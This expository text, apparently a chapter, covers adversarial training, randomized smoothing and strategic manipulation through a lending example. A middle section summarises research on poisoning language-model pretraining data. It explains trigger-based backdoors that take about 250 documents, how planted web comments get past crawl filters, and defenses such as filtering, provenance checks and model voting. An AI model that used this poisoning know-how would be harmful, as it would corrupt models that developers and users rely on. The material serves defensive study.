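The worst-case penalty depends on how the adversary's change is limited. Limiting the length of the change to $t$ gives $t\|w\|$, as above. If the adversary may instead change every input by up to $t$, it moves each one in the direction that increases the error, and the prediction shifts by $t(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$. The lasso, another standard method, penalizes the same sum of absolute weights.

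In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on the records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten input variables. As they raised the limit on the error in each input, the coefficients from adversarial training followed almost the same paths as those from the lasso. When they instead limited the length of the error vector, the coefficients resembled those from ridge regression, except that a large enough limit made them all exactly zero, while ridge regression only brings them close to zero.

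In the loan example, if the incomes are correct and everything is normally distributed, their formula gives a cutoff equal to the covariance of income and repayment divided by the average absolute deviation of repayment, or $2/1.78 = 1.12$. So if every new applicant can misstate income by 1,120, the safest linear model ignores income.

A budget can also limit the total change to each column of the training table, leaving the adversary free to divide it among the records. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove that the worst-case problem is then

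$$\min_w\ \|y - Xw\| + \sum_j c_j|w_j|,$$

where $X$ is the table of inputs, $y$ lists the outcomes and $c_j$ limits the length of the change to column $j$. The change to column $j$ can lengthen the list of residuals by at most $c_j|w_j|$. The adversary reaches this maximum in every column at once by making each column's errors proportional to the residuals. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) calls the resulting method the square-root lasso and distinguishes it from adversarial training, which limits the change to each record.

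The lasso sets weak coefficients to exactly zero because its penalty rises at a constant rate from zero, so an input gets weight only if it improves the fit at least that fast. The ridge penalty is almost flat near zero, so even a weak input keeps a small weight. Xu and colleagues explain the lasso's zeros through robustness, arguing that an input gets weight only if it stays relevant under every permitted change.

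Worst-case training can also produce penalties other than the lasso. Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret showed in 1997 that limiting the error jointly across the whole table gives a penalty on $\|w\|$, as the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) obtains the elastic net, which combines ridge and lasso penalties, by limiting the adversary's error both in each column and across the whole table.

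A model with more weights than records can usually fit every record exactly in many ways. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then produces the exact fit with the smallest weights, as long as the limit on input error is below a threshold that they calculate. Adversarial training with a small limit therefore does not stop a model from fitting wrong labels.

### Opposite adjustments for estimation and prediction

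In the file with ordinary typing errors, recorded income and repayment had a covariance of $C = 2$, and recorded income had a variance of $V = 1.25$, of which 0.25 was error. An economist who wants the true slope subtracts the error variance and gets $C/(V - 0.25) = 2$. If the bank will forecast from incomes that contain further random errors with a variance of 0.25, perhaps because a second clerk copies the first clerk's figures, the covariance stays at 2 but the variance rises to 1.5. The best slope for prediction is then $C/(V + 0.25) = 1.33$.

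Noise injection prepares the model for noisier inputs by further shrinking a slope that random error has already shrunk. SIMEX, one of the classical corrections, also adds noise, but only to measure how fast the slope shrinks as noise increases. It then extrapolates back to estimate the slope without measurement error.

The best slope shrinks even more when an adversary chooses the error. If the adversary can alter the recorded incomes with an average squared change of 0.25, the formula from Xu and colleagues gives a best slope of exactly 1. The table shows each slope's average squared prediction error in three situations.

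| Slope | Same errors as in the file | Further random error | Worst further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (true slope) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.83 |
| 1.60 (ordinary fit) | 1.80 | 2.44 | 4.59 |
| 1.33 (noise injection) | 1.89 | 2.33 | 4.17 |
| 1.00 (worst-case fit) | 2.25 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

The true slope gives the worst predictions when the inputs contain further errors, whether random or adversarial. The slope that best withstands an adversary is half the true slope.

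Xu and colleagues suggest setting $c_j$ so that random error would rarely exceed it. This is cautious for random error, because the method protects against errors that line up with the residuals, and a clerk's slips do not. In the table, it would mean using a slope of 1.00 where 1.33 predicts better.

### Claims that robust optimization reduces bias

Robust optimization means choosing the solution that performs best under the worst permitted data. *Robust Optimization for Inference on Machine Learning Generated Variables* (Schecter and Li, 2024) proposes it to reduce bias in the coefficients of regressions whose variables come from a machine-learning model. The estimator has the ridge form, so with a single input it increases the denominator $V$, but removing the bias from classical error requires decreasing $V$.

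In their main simulation, the robust estimator was slightly more biased than ordinary least squares. They generated 10,000 records with three slightly correlated inputs, each with a true coefficient of 1, and added random errors between −1 and 1 to the inputs and the outcome. They treated 1,000 records as having known true values, fitted the models to the other 9,000, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The average bias, relative to the true coefficients, was 0.218 for ordinary least squares and 0.226 for the robust estimator. Adding an explicit correction reduced the bias to 0.038.

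The correction uses the 1,000 known records to estimate how the errors vary with the recorded values, much as regression calibration does. The validation sample therefore removed the bias, which robust optimization had slightly increased. Schecter and Li acknowledge that their uncorrected estimator is more biased than least squares. They also prove that the two estimates converge in large samples if the penalty becomes small relative to the data, so the same correction should work on an ordinary least-squares fit.

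They recommend the uncorrected version for hypothesis tests because it gave larger test statistics. But all the true coefficients were 1, so the simulation could not reveal false positives. With correlated inputs, a ridge penalty can give a nonzero coefficient to an input that has no effect, and a larger test statistic would then be misleading.

*Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (Gorissen and den Hertog, 2015) reports 1,000 simulated regressions, each with 15 records, a true intercept of 2 and a true slope of 5. The regressions were fitted by minimizing the sum of absolute residuals, with and without protection against input errors. Both fits estimated the coefficients well. The worst-case sum was 91.994 without protection and 91.973 with it, a difference of about 0.02%. Two approximate versions of the robust method did worse than no protection,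 with a worst-case sum of 99.322.

Robust optimization had little bias to remove in this simulation because the errors were small and independent of the recorded input, as in Berkson error, which does not shrink the slope. The result shows that protecting against input error can do little harm and little good when the data already determine the slope well.

Shrinkage can move a manipulated slope towards the truth, but only by luck. The dishonest employee's two attacks produced slopes of 4.16 and 1.18. Adding 0.25 to the variance of recorded income shrinks these to 2.13 and 1.02. The inflated slope is then close to the true value of 2, but the deflated one is further from it. A bank with only the altered file cannot tell which case it is in.

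### The cost of protection in a linear model

In *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) derive the best weights when an adversary can move each new input by up to a fixed distance. They measure error against the true line, leaving out the part of the outcome that the inputs don't explain. Applied to correctly recorded incomes in the loan example, their result gives 2, the true slope, as the best slope when applicants can misstate income by at most about 800. Beyond that the best slope falls, reaching zero at about 1,250. At 1,000 the best slope is 1, which reduces the worst-case squared error from 4 to 3.6 but raises the error on honest applications from 0 to 1.

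The protection raises the ordinary error even at small limits if the adversary knows how much each applicant will repay. With a limit of 500 per applicant, the best slope is about 1.46. It reduces the worst-case squared error from 3.60 to 3.15 but raises the ordinary error from 1.00 to 1.29.

Noise injection can give a linear model the same protection, but it needs much more noise. Suppose the bank has 100 independent, equally useful inputs instead of one, and the vector of their true weights has length 2. Random changes of length 0.5 shrink the weights by only 0.25%, and the worst-case error stays at 3.59. To lower it to 3.15, as adversarial training does, the bank would have to inject noise of length about 6.1, twelve times the adversary's limit. It needs this much because only a small part of a random change lies along the direction of the weights, as is also true at prediction time.

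### Adversarial training for neural networks

There is no simple formula for the worst change to a neural network's input, so the training algorithm has to search for it. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as an inner search for the change that raises the loss most, inside an outer search for the parameters that lower it. The inner search normally uses projected gradient descent.

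1. Take a small batch of training records with their labels, and start each input at a random point within the permitted limit.
2. Calculate how the loss responds to each input value, and move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the input has moved beyond the limit, return it to the nearest permitted point. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example ten times.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered inputs with the original labels, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it.
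5. Take the next batch and search again, because the most harmful changes are different for the adjusted network.

Each inner step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten inner steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The search can also miss the worst change, and a network trained against a weak search may resist only weak attacks. This happened in the *PRBench* tests to the network trained on the worst of several random changes.

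For kernel methods, which fit a curved function as a linear model of many transformed inputs, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and their co-authors avoid searching for the worst input error by letting the adversary alter the transformed inputs directly. The worst-case loss is then $(|r| + t\|f\|)^2$, where $\|f\|$ measures the size of the fitted function, and an algorithm can minimize it by repeating a weighted ridge regression. With a suitable choice of $t$, this loss is at least as large as the loss from any permitted change to the original inputs, so reducing it also limits the loss from those changes.

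Their work also separates two reasons for training against an adversary. A bank that wants accurate predictions on unaltered inputs can reduce the limit in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as it collects more records, without knowing how noisy the outcomes are. But if it expects applicants to misstate income by up to 500, it has to keep the limit at 500 however many records it has.

Another training method, TRADES, lets the analyst choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Its loss is the error on the unaltered input plus a weighted measure of how far the worst change to the input moves the prediction. Peng and Yang prove that, with squared loss and equal weights, this sum minus the unavoidable noise in the outcome is within a constant factor of the worst-case error.

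A model needs to be both accurate and resistant to attack. One that approves every loan applicant can't be attacked, because its answer never changes, but it is useless for lending. A model trained only for accuracy may rely on a fragile pattern, like the faint brightness difference between the cat and dog pictures. Adversarial training discourages relying on such patterns, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures if no sturdier pattern is as informative.

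Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, cite experiments and simple theoretical examples in which robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy, but argue that these don't prove a trade-off for every kind of model. A shortage of data may be part of the difficulty. In one simplified problem they describe, a fixed number of training records is enough without an adversary, but if an adversary can alter every input, the number needed grows to the order of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is about 55 times as many records, ignoring constants. Adversarially trained models also tend to make much larger errors on new attacked inputs than on the attacked inputs they were trained on.

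Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under attack, remained well below ordinary accuracy in recent tests. In the 2025 *PRBench* tests, even the ResNet-18 trained on worst-case changes reached only 46% under the strongest attack. ResNet-18 is a fairly small network, so 46% is not the limit of what adversarial training can achieve. But in 2026 tests of models that answer questions about images, Chen and colleagues found that being more capable did not by itself make newer models robust.

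Testing a model with particular attacks can only overstate its robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find errors that the tests missed. Guaranteeing a level of robust accuracy requires a mathematical argument that covers every permitted change to the input.

### Certifying a decision with random noise

Randomized smoothing obtains such a guarantee by adding random noise at prediction time. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input of each copy, runs an existing model on the copies, and gives the answer that the model returns most often. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, which is a new model called the smoothed model.

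Suppose there are two possible answers, and the original model approves a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. An adversary then adds a vector $\delta$ of length $R$ to the application, which shifts the centre of the noise by $\delta$. How far can the share of approvals fall?

How far the approvals fall depends on which inputs the original model approves, and the bank can assume the worst case. After the move, noisy copies become less common on the side the adversary moved away from and more common on the side it moved towards. The size of this change at any point depends only on the point's position along $\delta$. The approvals therefore fall most if the model approves everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and rejects everything beyond it.

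For the approved side to contain a share $p$ of the original copies, the boundary must be at a distance of $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the application. (As before, a standard normal variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$.) Moving the centre a distance $R$ towards the boundary leaves a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{s}\right)$$

on the approved side. This stays above one half as long as

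$$R < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 = 1.16$. A change of length 1 would leave at least 63% of the copies approved, so the majority decision could not switch.

This is the same formula that linked errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example. That earlier use required a roughly flat boundary because it described the original model. The guarantee for the smoothed model holds whatever the shape of the original model's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

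### How much a certificate covers

The bank has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, and extra copies again increase the radius only slowly. With $s = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, 10,000 unanimous approvals give a radius of 1.72, and a million give only 2.26. If $p$ is close to one half, the radius is close to zero and the bank may be unable to certify anything.

More noise increases the radius only if the model still classifies the noisy inputs reliably. With $s = 1$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius would be 2.33. But if the noise reduces $p$ to 0.80, the radius is only 0.84, less than with half the noise. The original model usually needs training on noisy images to remain accurate. Noise injection is useful for this training, though it offers little protection without the vote.

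A radius that sounds large can also allow only tiny changes to each input value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an adversary changes all 3,072 of them equally, a total length of 1.16 allows a change of 0.021 in each, or about 5 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For an image with 150,528 values, it allows less than one step. The certificate also doesn't cover changes that exceed the radius but wouldn't mislead a person, such as shifting the whole image sideways.

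Pinot and colleagues analyse a simpler model that answers from a single noisy copy. They prove that a change of length $R$ alters the probability of any set of answers by at most $2\Phi(R/2s) - 1$, or 38 percentage points when $R$ and $s$ are both 0.5. On CIFAR-10, their models with noise reached over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and 45% guaranteed accuracy against changes of length up to 0.5. The 46% from *PRBench* is not directly comparable, because that test limited the change to each pixel value and measured accuracy under a particular attack.

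A certificate guarantees that the answer won't change, but the answer can still be wrong. If someone has altered the training files so that the model approves a certain kind of bad applicant, the model may approve nearly every noisy copy of such an application. The smoothed model would then certify the wrong decision with a large radius.

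## Random and targeted corruption of language-model training data

A language model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it trains on billions of tokens of text, mostly from the public web, where strangers can add text. Poisoning is adding text to change what the model learns. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

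Two sets of experiments measured the effects of adding gibberish to pretraining data. In one, predictions on ordinary text gradually worsened as the share of gibberish rose. In the other, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean text. These results are compatible because the first concerns ordinary text, while the second concerns text containing the backdoor's trigger.

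### Gibberish in random places

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. They inserted short artificial conversations with random characters as replies at random places in the text, until the conversations made up a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens. For each share, they compared the model with one of the same design, trained for the same length without the insertions.

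Their measure of quality was perplexity on clean text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase due to the gibberish approximately followed a power law,

$$\frac{\text{perplexity with gibberish}}{\text{perplexity without}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^a.$$

If $a = 1$, doubling the share of gibberish doubles the loss of quality. If $a = 2$, it quadruples the loss, and if $a = 0.5$, it raises the loss by 41%.

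The fitted exponent started near 1, then during training fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. By the end of training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher for larger models. Size may not be the only reason, because the largest model's listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what Halder and colleagues' formula for training length gives.

### Why smooth models predict a squared law

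Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$. Its loss is $h\theta^2/2$ on clean text, where the best value is 0, and $(\theta-1)^2/2$ on gibberish, where the best value is 1. The constant $h$ measures how firmly the clean text holds the parameter in place. Training on the mixture minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{h\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \theta = \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)h + \varepsilon}.$$

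With $h = 1$, the parameter moves to $\theta = \varepsilon$ and the clean loss rises by $\varepsilon^2/2$. One per cent gibberish adds 0.00005 to the loss, and two per cent adds 0.0002. The parameter moves in proportion to the share of gibberish, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the move.

Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for small changes its relative increase should also follow the squared law.

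An exponent of 1 can arise when training stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum, because the loss still has a slope there and changes in proportion to a small move of the parameters. Halder and colleagues propose a different mechanism for fractional exponents, which they work out exactly for a linear regression where a few clean records have very large values. The analyst caps every record's influence at a level $\tau$. A higher cap preserves more of the information in the rare large records but also gives each false record more influence. The best cap depends on $\varepsilon$, and this dependence breaks the smoothness that the squared law requires.

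Suppose the probability that a clean value exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. Ignoring constants, the added loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + \varepsilon\tau\right)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{\tau^2} + \varepsilon\tau^2,$$

depending on whether there are many clean records for each parameter or only a few. With the best cap, these come to $4\varepsilon$ and $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If 0.01% of the records are false, that is 0.0004 with many clean records per parameter and 0.02 with few, a fiftyfold difference.

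The same amount of corruption does more harm when clean records are scarce. Plentiful clean records dilute the false ones, so every parameter shifts by a small amount of order $\varepsilon\tau$. When clean records are scarce, most parameters are unaffected, but a share of order $\varepsilon$ shifts by about $\tau$ because there is little clean data to outweigh the false records affecting them.

The link between this regression and language models is still a conjecture. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap, because parameters that have little effect on the loss change slowly during training. They acknowledge that several of the assumptions are untested and that the power law may change at much smaller shares of gibberish.

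### Gibberish tied to a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, inserted training documents in which a trigger phrase came between ordinary text and gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many. For each combination of model size and token count, they included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setting three times. They considered the backdoor successful if the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

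With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not plant the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they were not noticeably better protected.

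Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

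### Why clean data do not dilute a backdoor

Suppose an employee of the bank adds 250 false files with an occupation code that no genuine applicant uses, and marks them all as repaid. The false files are 2.4% of the total if there are 10,000 genuine ones and 0.0025% if there are 10 million. In both cases they are the only files with that code, so a model flexible enough to treat the code separately will learn to approve anyone who enters it. A straight line fitted to income can't treat the code separately. If the employee had scattered 250 false labels among ordinary applicants, the genuine files of similar people would have outweighed them.

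The one-parameter example gives the same result. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01% and $h = 1$, the parameter moves one ten-thousandth of the way towards the value that best fits the gibberish. If the parameter matters only after the trigger, which clean text almost never contains, $h$ might be one hundred-millionth, and the parameter then moves 99.99% of the way. The clean loss rises by 0.000000005 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that number could not tell a harmless shift from an almost complete one. This is consistent with the squared law, which applies only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $h$.

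This example assumes that training continues until the parameter settles. A single document would then be enough if clean text never contained the trigger. In practice, each training step moves the parameters only a little, which may be why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues found that the attack required more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step. They similarly suggest that the model may need a certain number of steps on poisoned data.

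A backdoor is also hard to detect from average loss because test data rarely contain the trigger. If one test document in a million contains it, and the loss on that document rises from 3 to 12, the average rises by 0.000009.

The trigger can also be a dialect. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned models on data that included a few toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models' replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, but their replies to the same prompts in standard English changed little. A test set written mostly in standard English would miss most of this harm.

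### What the two sets of experiments cannot settle

These two studies don't support a numerical comparison of the harm from targeted and random gibberish. Halder and colleagues measured predictions on clean text, whereas Souly and colleagues measured what models wrote after a trigger. The models also differed in size and training data, and Halder and colleagues used larger shares of gibberish because they wanted a measurable loss of overall quality. If the law from Halder and colleagues held with an exponent of 1 down to 0.00016%, the loss of quality at that share would be about 6,000 times smaller than at 1%, but nobody has tested the law at such small shares.

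The corruption in the two studies was also partly alike. Every conversation that Halder and colleagues inserted contained a fixed trigger too, and only the trigger's position and the characters in the reply were random. Their models may also have learned a backdoor, but the power law describes only results on clean text. The two results therefore differ at least as much in what the researchers measured as in what they inserted. To compare the effects directly, researchers could train matched models on the same amount of gibberish, with and without a trigger, and measure both outcomes in each model.

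### Whether planted text reaches the model

Both experiments put the gibberish directly into the training data. An outsider can only put text on the web and hope that a developer collects and keeps it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for comments on web pages. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages instead of posting them on real sites.

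Of about 182,000 pages in a large public web archive, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced these with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of those pages. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13%, so an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get text from 250 of them into the training data. Online advertisements did not work at all, because their text does not appear in the pages the crawler saves.

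The true number of attempts may be much higher. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown of commenting systems, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, or about 820,000 attempts. The simulated comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. However, the estimate covers only one set of filters, and other developers may use weaker ones.

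Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text favouring one of two competing companies, such as one carmaker over another. They fixed the share of planted tokens, but we can calculate the number because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The table compares two models that saw similar amounts of planted text but very different amounts of clean text.

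| Parameters | Share of tokens planted | Planted tokens (approximate) | Rise in preference for the favoured company (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had nearly the same effect, even though their shares of the training data differed by a factor of ten. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, and extends it to opinions without a rare trigger. The check is rough, because the larger model might also learn more from each example.

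Fine-tuning on clean conversations weakened the effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted text at 0.1% of tokens raised the preference by 19.0 points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

A backdoor may survive further training longer than an opinion trained into a model, because clean conversations do not contain the backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly during further pretraining on clean data, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full fine-tuning that commercial models undergo, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

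### Filtering, rewriting and provenance

Graf and colleagues tested filters that detect poor writing, not attacks. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so most of the removals were largely unrelated to the planted text.

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web text before training on it, which removes planted gibberish much more often than planted claims in fluent English. In Graf and colleagues' test, the trigger and gibberish survived rephrasing in only 1.2% of documents, so an attacker would need about 21,000 documents for 250 to get through. The fluent claims survived in 65.3% of documents, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

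Neither method guarantees protection. If a filter removes 99% of planted documents, an attacker can plant a hundred times as many to get the same number through, or write them differently to evade the filter.

Provenance checks use the origin of a text instead of its content. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new additions. They did not test these proposals. Removing all comments would stop attackers from using them to corrupt training data, but it would also discard genuine discussions and would not help against a dishonest site owner.

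A secret random audit protected the bank because the bank could fit its line using only the 500 audited files. But 500 documents are too few to pretrain a language model, so an audit of the training data would have to find the false documents. If 250 of 200 million documents are false, a random check of 10,000 has about a 1.2% chance of including at least one of them.

### Separate models and a vote

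A developer can obtain a guarantee by dividing the training documents into separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. The rule that assigns a document to a part must depend only on that document, so that adding one does not move the others. Each added document can then affect only one model. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the next has $n_2$, then $m$ added documents cannot change the result as long as

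$$m < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2},$$

because each can at most take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. Altering an existing document may count twice, since it can leave one part and enter another.

The guarantee covers any text the attacker might write, including a backdoor nobody has thought of. It holds up to a fixed number of the attacker's documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, which suits this threat. Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for changes to an input, but not for changes to the training data.

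The drawback is that each model trains on only a small part of the data. The leading answer must be more than 500 votes ahead to withstand 250 added documents, so the defense needs at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens between them leaves about 520 million each, enough for a 26-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. That is one five-hundredth the size of the model that the full data could train. The models would also have to vote on every token they write.

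The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. If a backdoor needs more than 100 documents, 250 can corrupt at most two models, and in a vote among five the other three would outvote them. Each of the five could have about 2.6 billion parameters, within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. But this calculation relies on a threshold measured for one kind of backdoor, and an attacker who found one that needs fewer documents could defeat the vote.

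## Errors produced by incentives and by selection

A loan applicant who overstates income is only trying to get the loan, whereas someone who plants gibberish in training data is trying to damage the model. Harmful errors can also arise without anyone choosing them. If a bank tries 1,000 scoring formulas on old files and keeps the one with the best result, that result will probably be partly luck. The applicant's error and the bank's both depend on the model or the score, so they are not random, but nobody chose them to do as much damage as possible. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

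### An applicant near the cutoff

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe self-interested error as a game. The bank moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. An applicant with true inputs $x$ then reports inputs $y$, at a cost of $c(x,y)$, and chooses $y$ to maximize

$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Approval is worth 2 more than rejection to an applicant, so a rejected applicant changes the inputs only if a change that would get them approved costs less than 2. The bank wants to classify as many applicants as possible correctly according to their true inputs.

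Suppose the bank wants to lend to everyone who truly earns at least 3,400, and that each 100 of overstatement costs the applicant 0.4 in forged paperwork and risk. Nobody will then overstate by 500 or more. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 3,400, everyone who earns between 2,900 and 3,400 reports 3,400 and gets a loan. If it publishes a cutoff of 3,900, only people who earn more than 3,400 can reach it, so the bank makes the right decisions. However, an applicant who earns 3,500 now has to overstate by 400, at a cost of 1.6, to get a loan that the bank wanted to give anyway, and an applicant with the same income who reports it honestly is refused.

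Raising the cutoff works because every error is upward and smaller than 500. A saboteur who could move each income by 500 in either direction would also push good applicants below the cutoff. The bank would misjudge everyone between 2,900 and 3,900 with a cutoff of 3,400, and everyone between 3,400 and 4,400 with a cutoff of 3,900. No cutoff makes this band narrower than 1,000. Hardt and colleagues similarly contrast their setting with early research on adversarial learning, which used zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In their setting both sides can gain, as when a good college admits a good student.

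The best response is easy to compute when the cost has a simple form, such as a price per unit of overstatement. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of local-search problems with no known efficient solution.

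The higher cutoff also fails if only some applicants exaggerate. Suppose incomes are evenly spread, with 1,000 applicants in every range of 500, and only half of the applicants are willing to overstate their income. A cutoff of 3,400 wrongly accepts 500 people, a cutoff of 3,900 wrongly rejects 500, and any cutoff in between produces a mix of both errors, 500 in total.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers classifiers that approve people with a certain probability. Suppose the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a reported income of 3,100 to one at 3,700. Overstating income by 100 then raises the chance by a sixth. This gain is worth 0.33 to the applicant, but the overstatement costs 0.4, so nobody overstates. The bank makes about 300 mistakes instead of 500, but two applicants with the same income can get different answers.

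### Giving less weight to inputs that people can change

Suppose the bank now lends in proportion to predicted repayment, so applicants gain more from exaggerating when the slope $s$ on recorded income is steeper. Let applicant $i$ overstate income by $g_i s$, where $g_i$ measures how easily that person can exaggerate. If $g_i$ were the same for everyone, only the intercept would change. If it varies independently of income and repayment with a standard deviation of 0.5, recorded income contains an error with a variance of $0.25s^2$. For a given slope this is just classical error around a constant shift, but the bank's own model sets its variance. With the earlier values for the loan example, the average squared prediction error is

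$$(2-s)^2 + 0.25s^4 + 1.$$

The true slope of 2 gives an error of 5.00. A bank that refits the line after each round of applications would move from 2 to 1, then to 1.6 and 1.22, and settle at about 1.36, with an error of 2.27. The best slope is 1.18, with an error of 2.16. Refitting misses it because the bank treats the current exaggeration as fixed each time. At 1.36 the line fits the current data as well as possible, so lowering the slope slightly barely worsens the fit but noticeably reduces the exaggeration.

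In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in general terms that people manipulate data more when decisions respond more strongly to it, which makes the data less informative. They conclude that a decision-maker should commit to a weaker response than the current data seem to justify.

Refitting does not always converge. In a simulation with three inputs, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found that a repeatedly refitted model alternated between two sets of weights. Its squared error was above 1,000 each time people responded to it, compared with 6.9 for a model that anticipated the response. They also note that the advice about lower weights has an exception when the people who can change an input most easily are also the ones the decision-maker wants to select, because the manipulation is then informative.

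### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested such a model on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded phone use, which digital lenders in Kenya also record to set credit limits. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to characteristics the app predicted, such as income or intelligence.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received no incentive, and in others they received a randomly chosen one, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The same payment per action changed the number of texts sent about 14 times as much as the number of calls made.

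The researchers then compared a standard lasso model with a robust model that allowed for these responses. To predict income, the lasso added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust model reduced the weight on calls slightly, to 0.54, and the weight on texts much more, to 0.11. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for testing different behaviour.

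The table gives the typical dollar gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics, averaged over all characteristics tested.

| Situation | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
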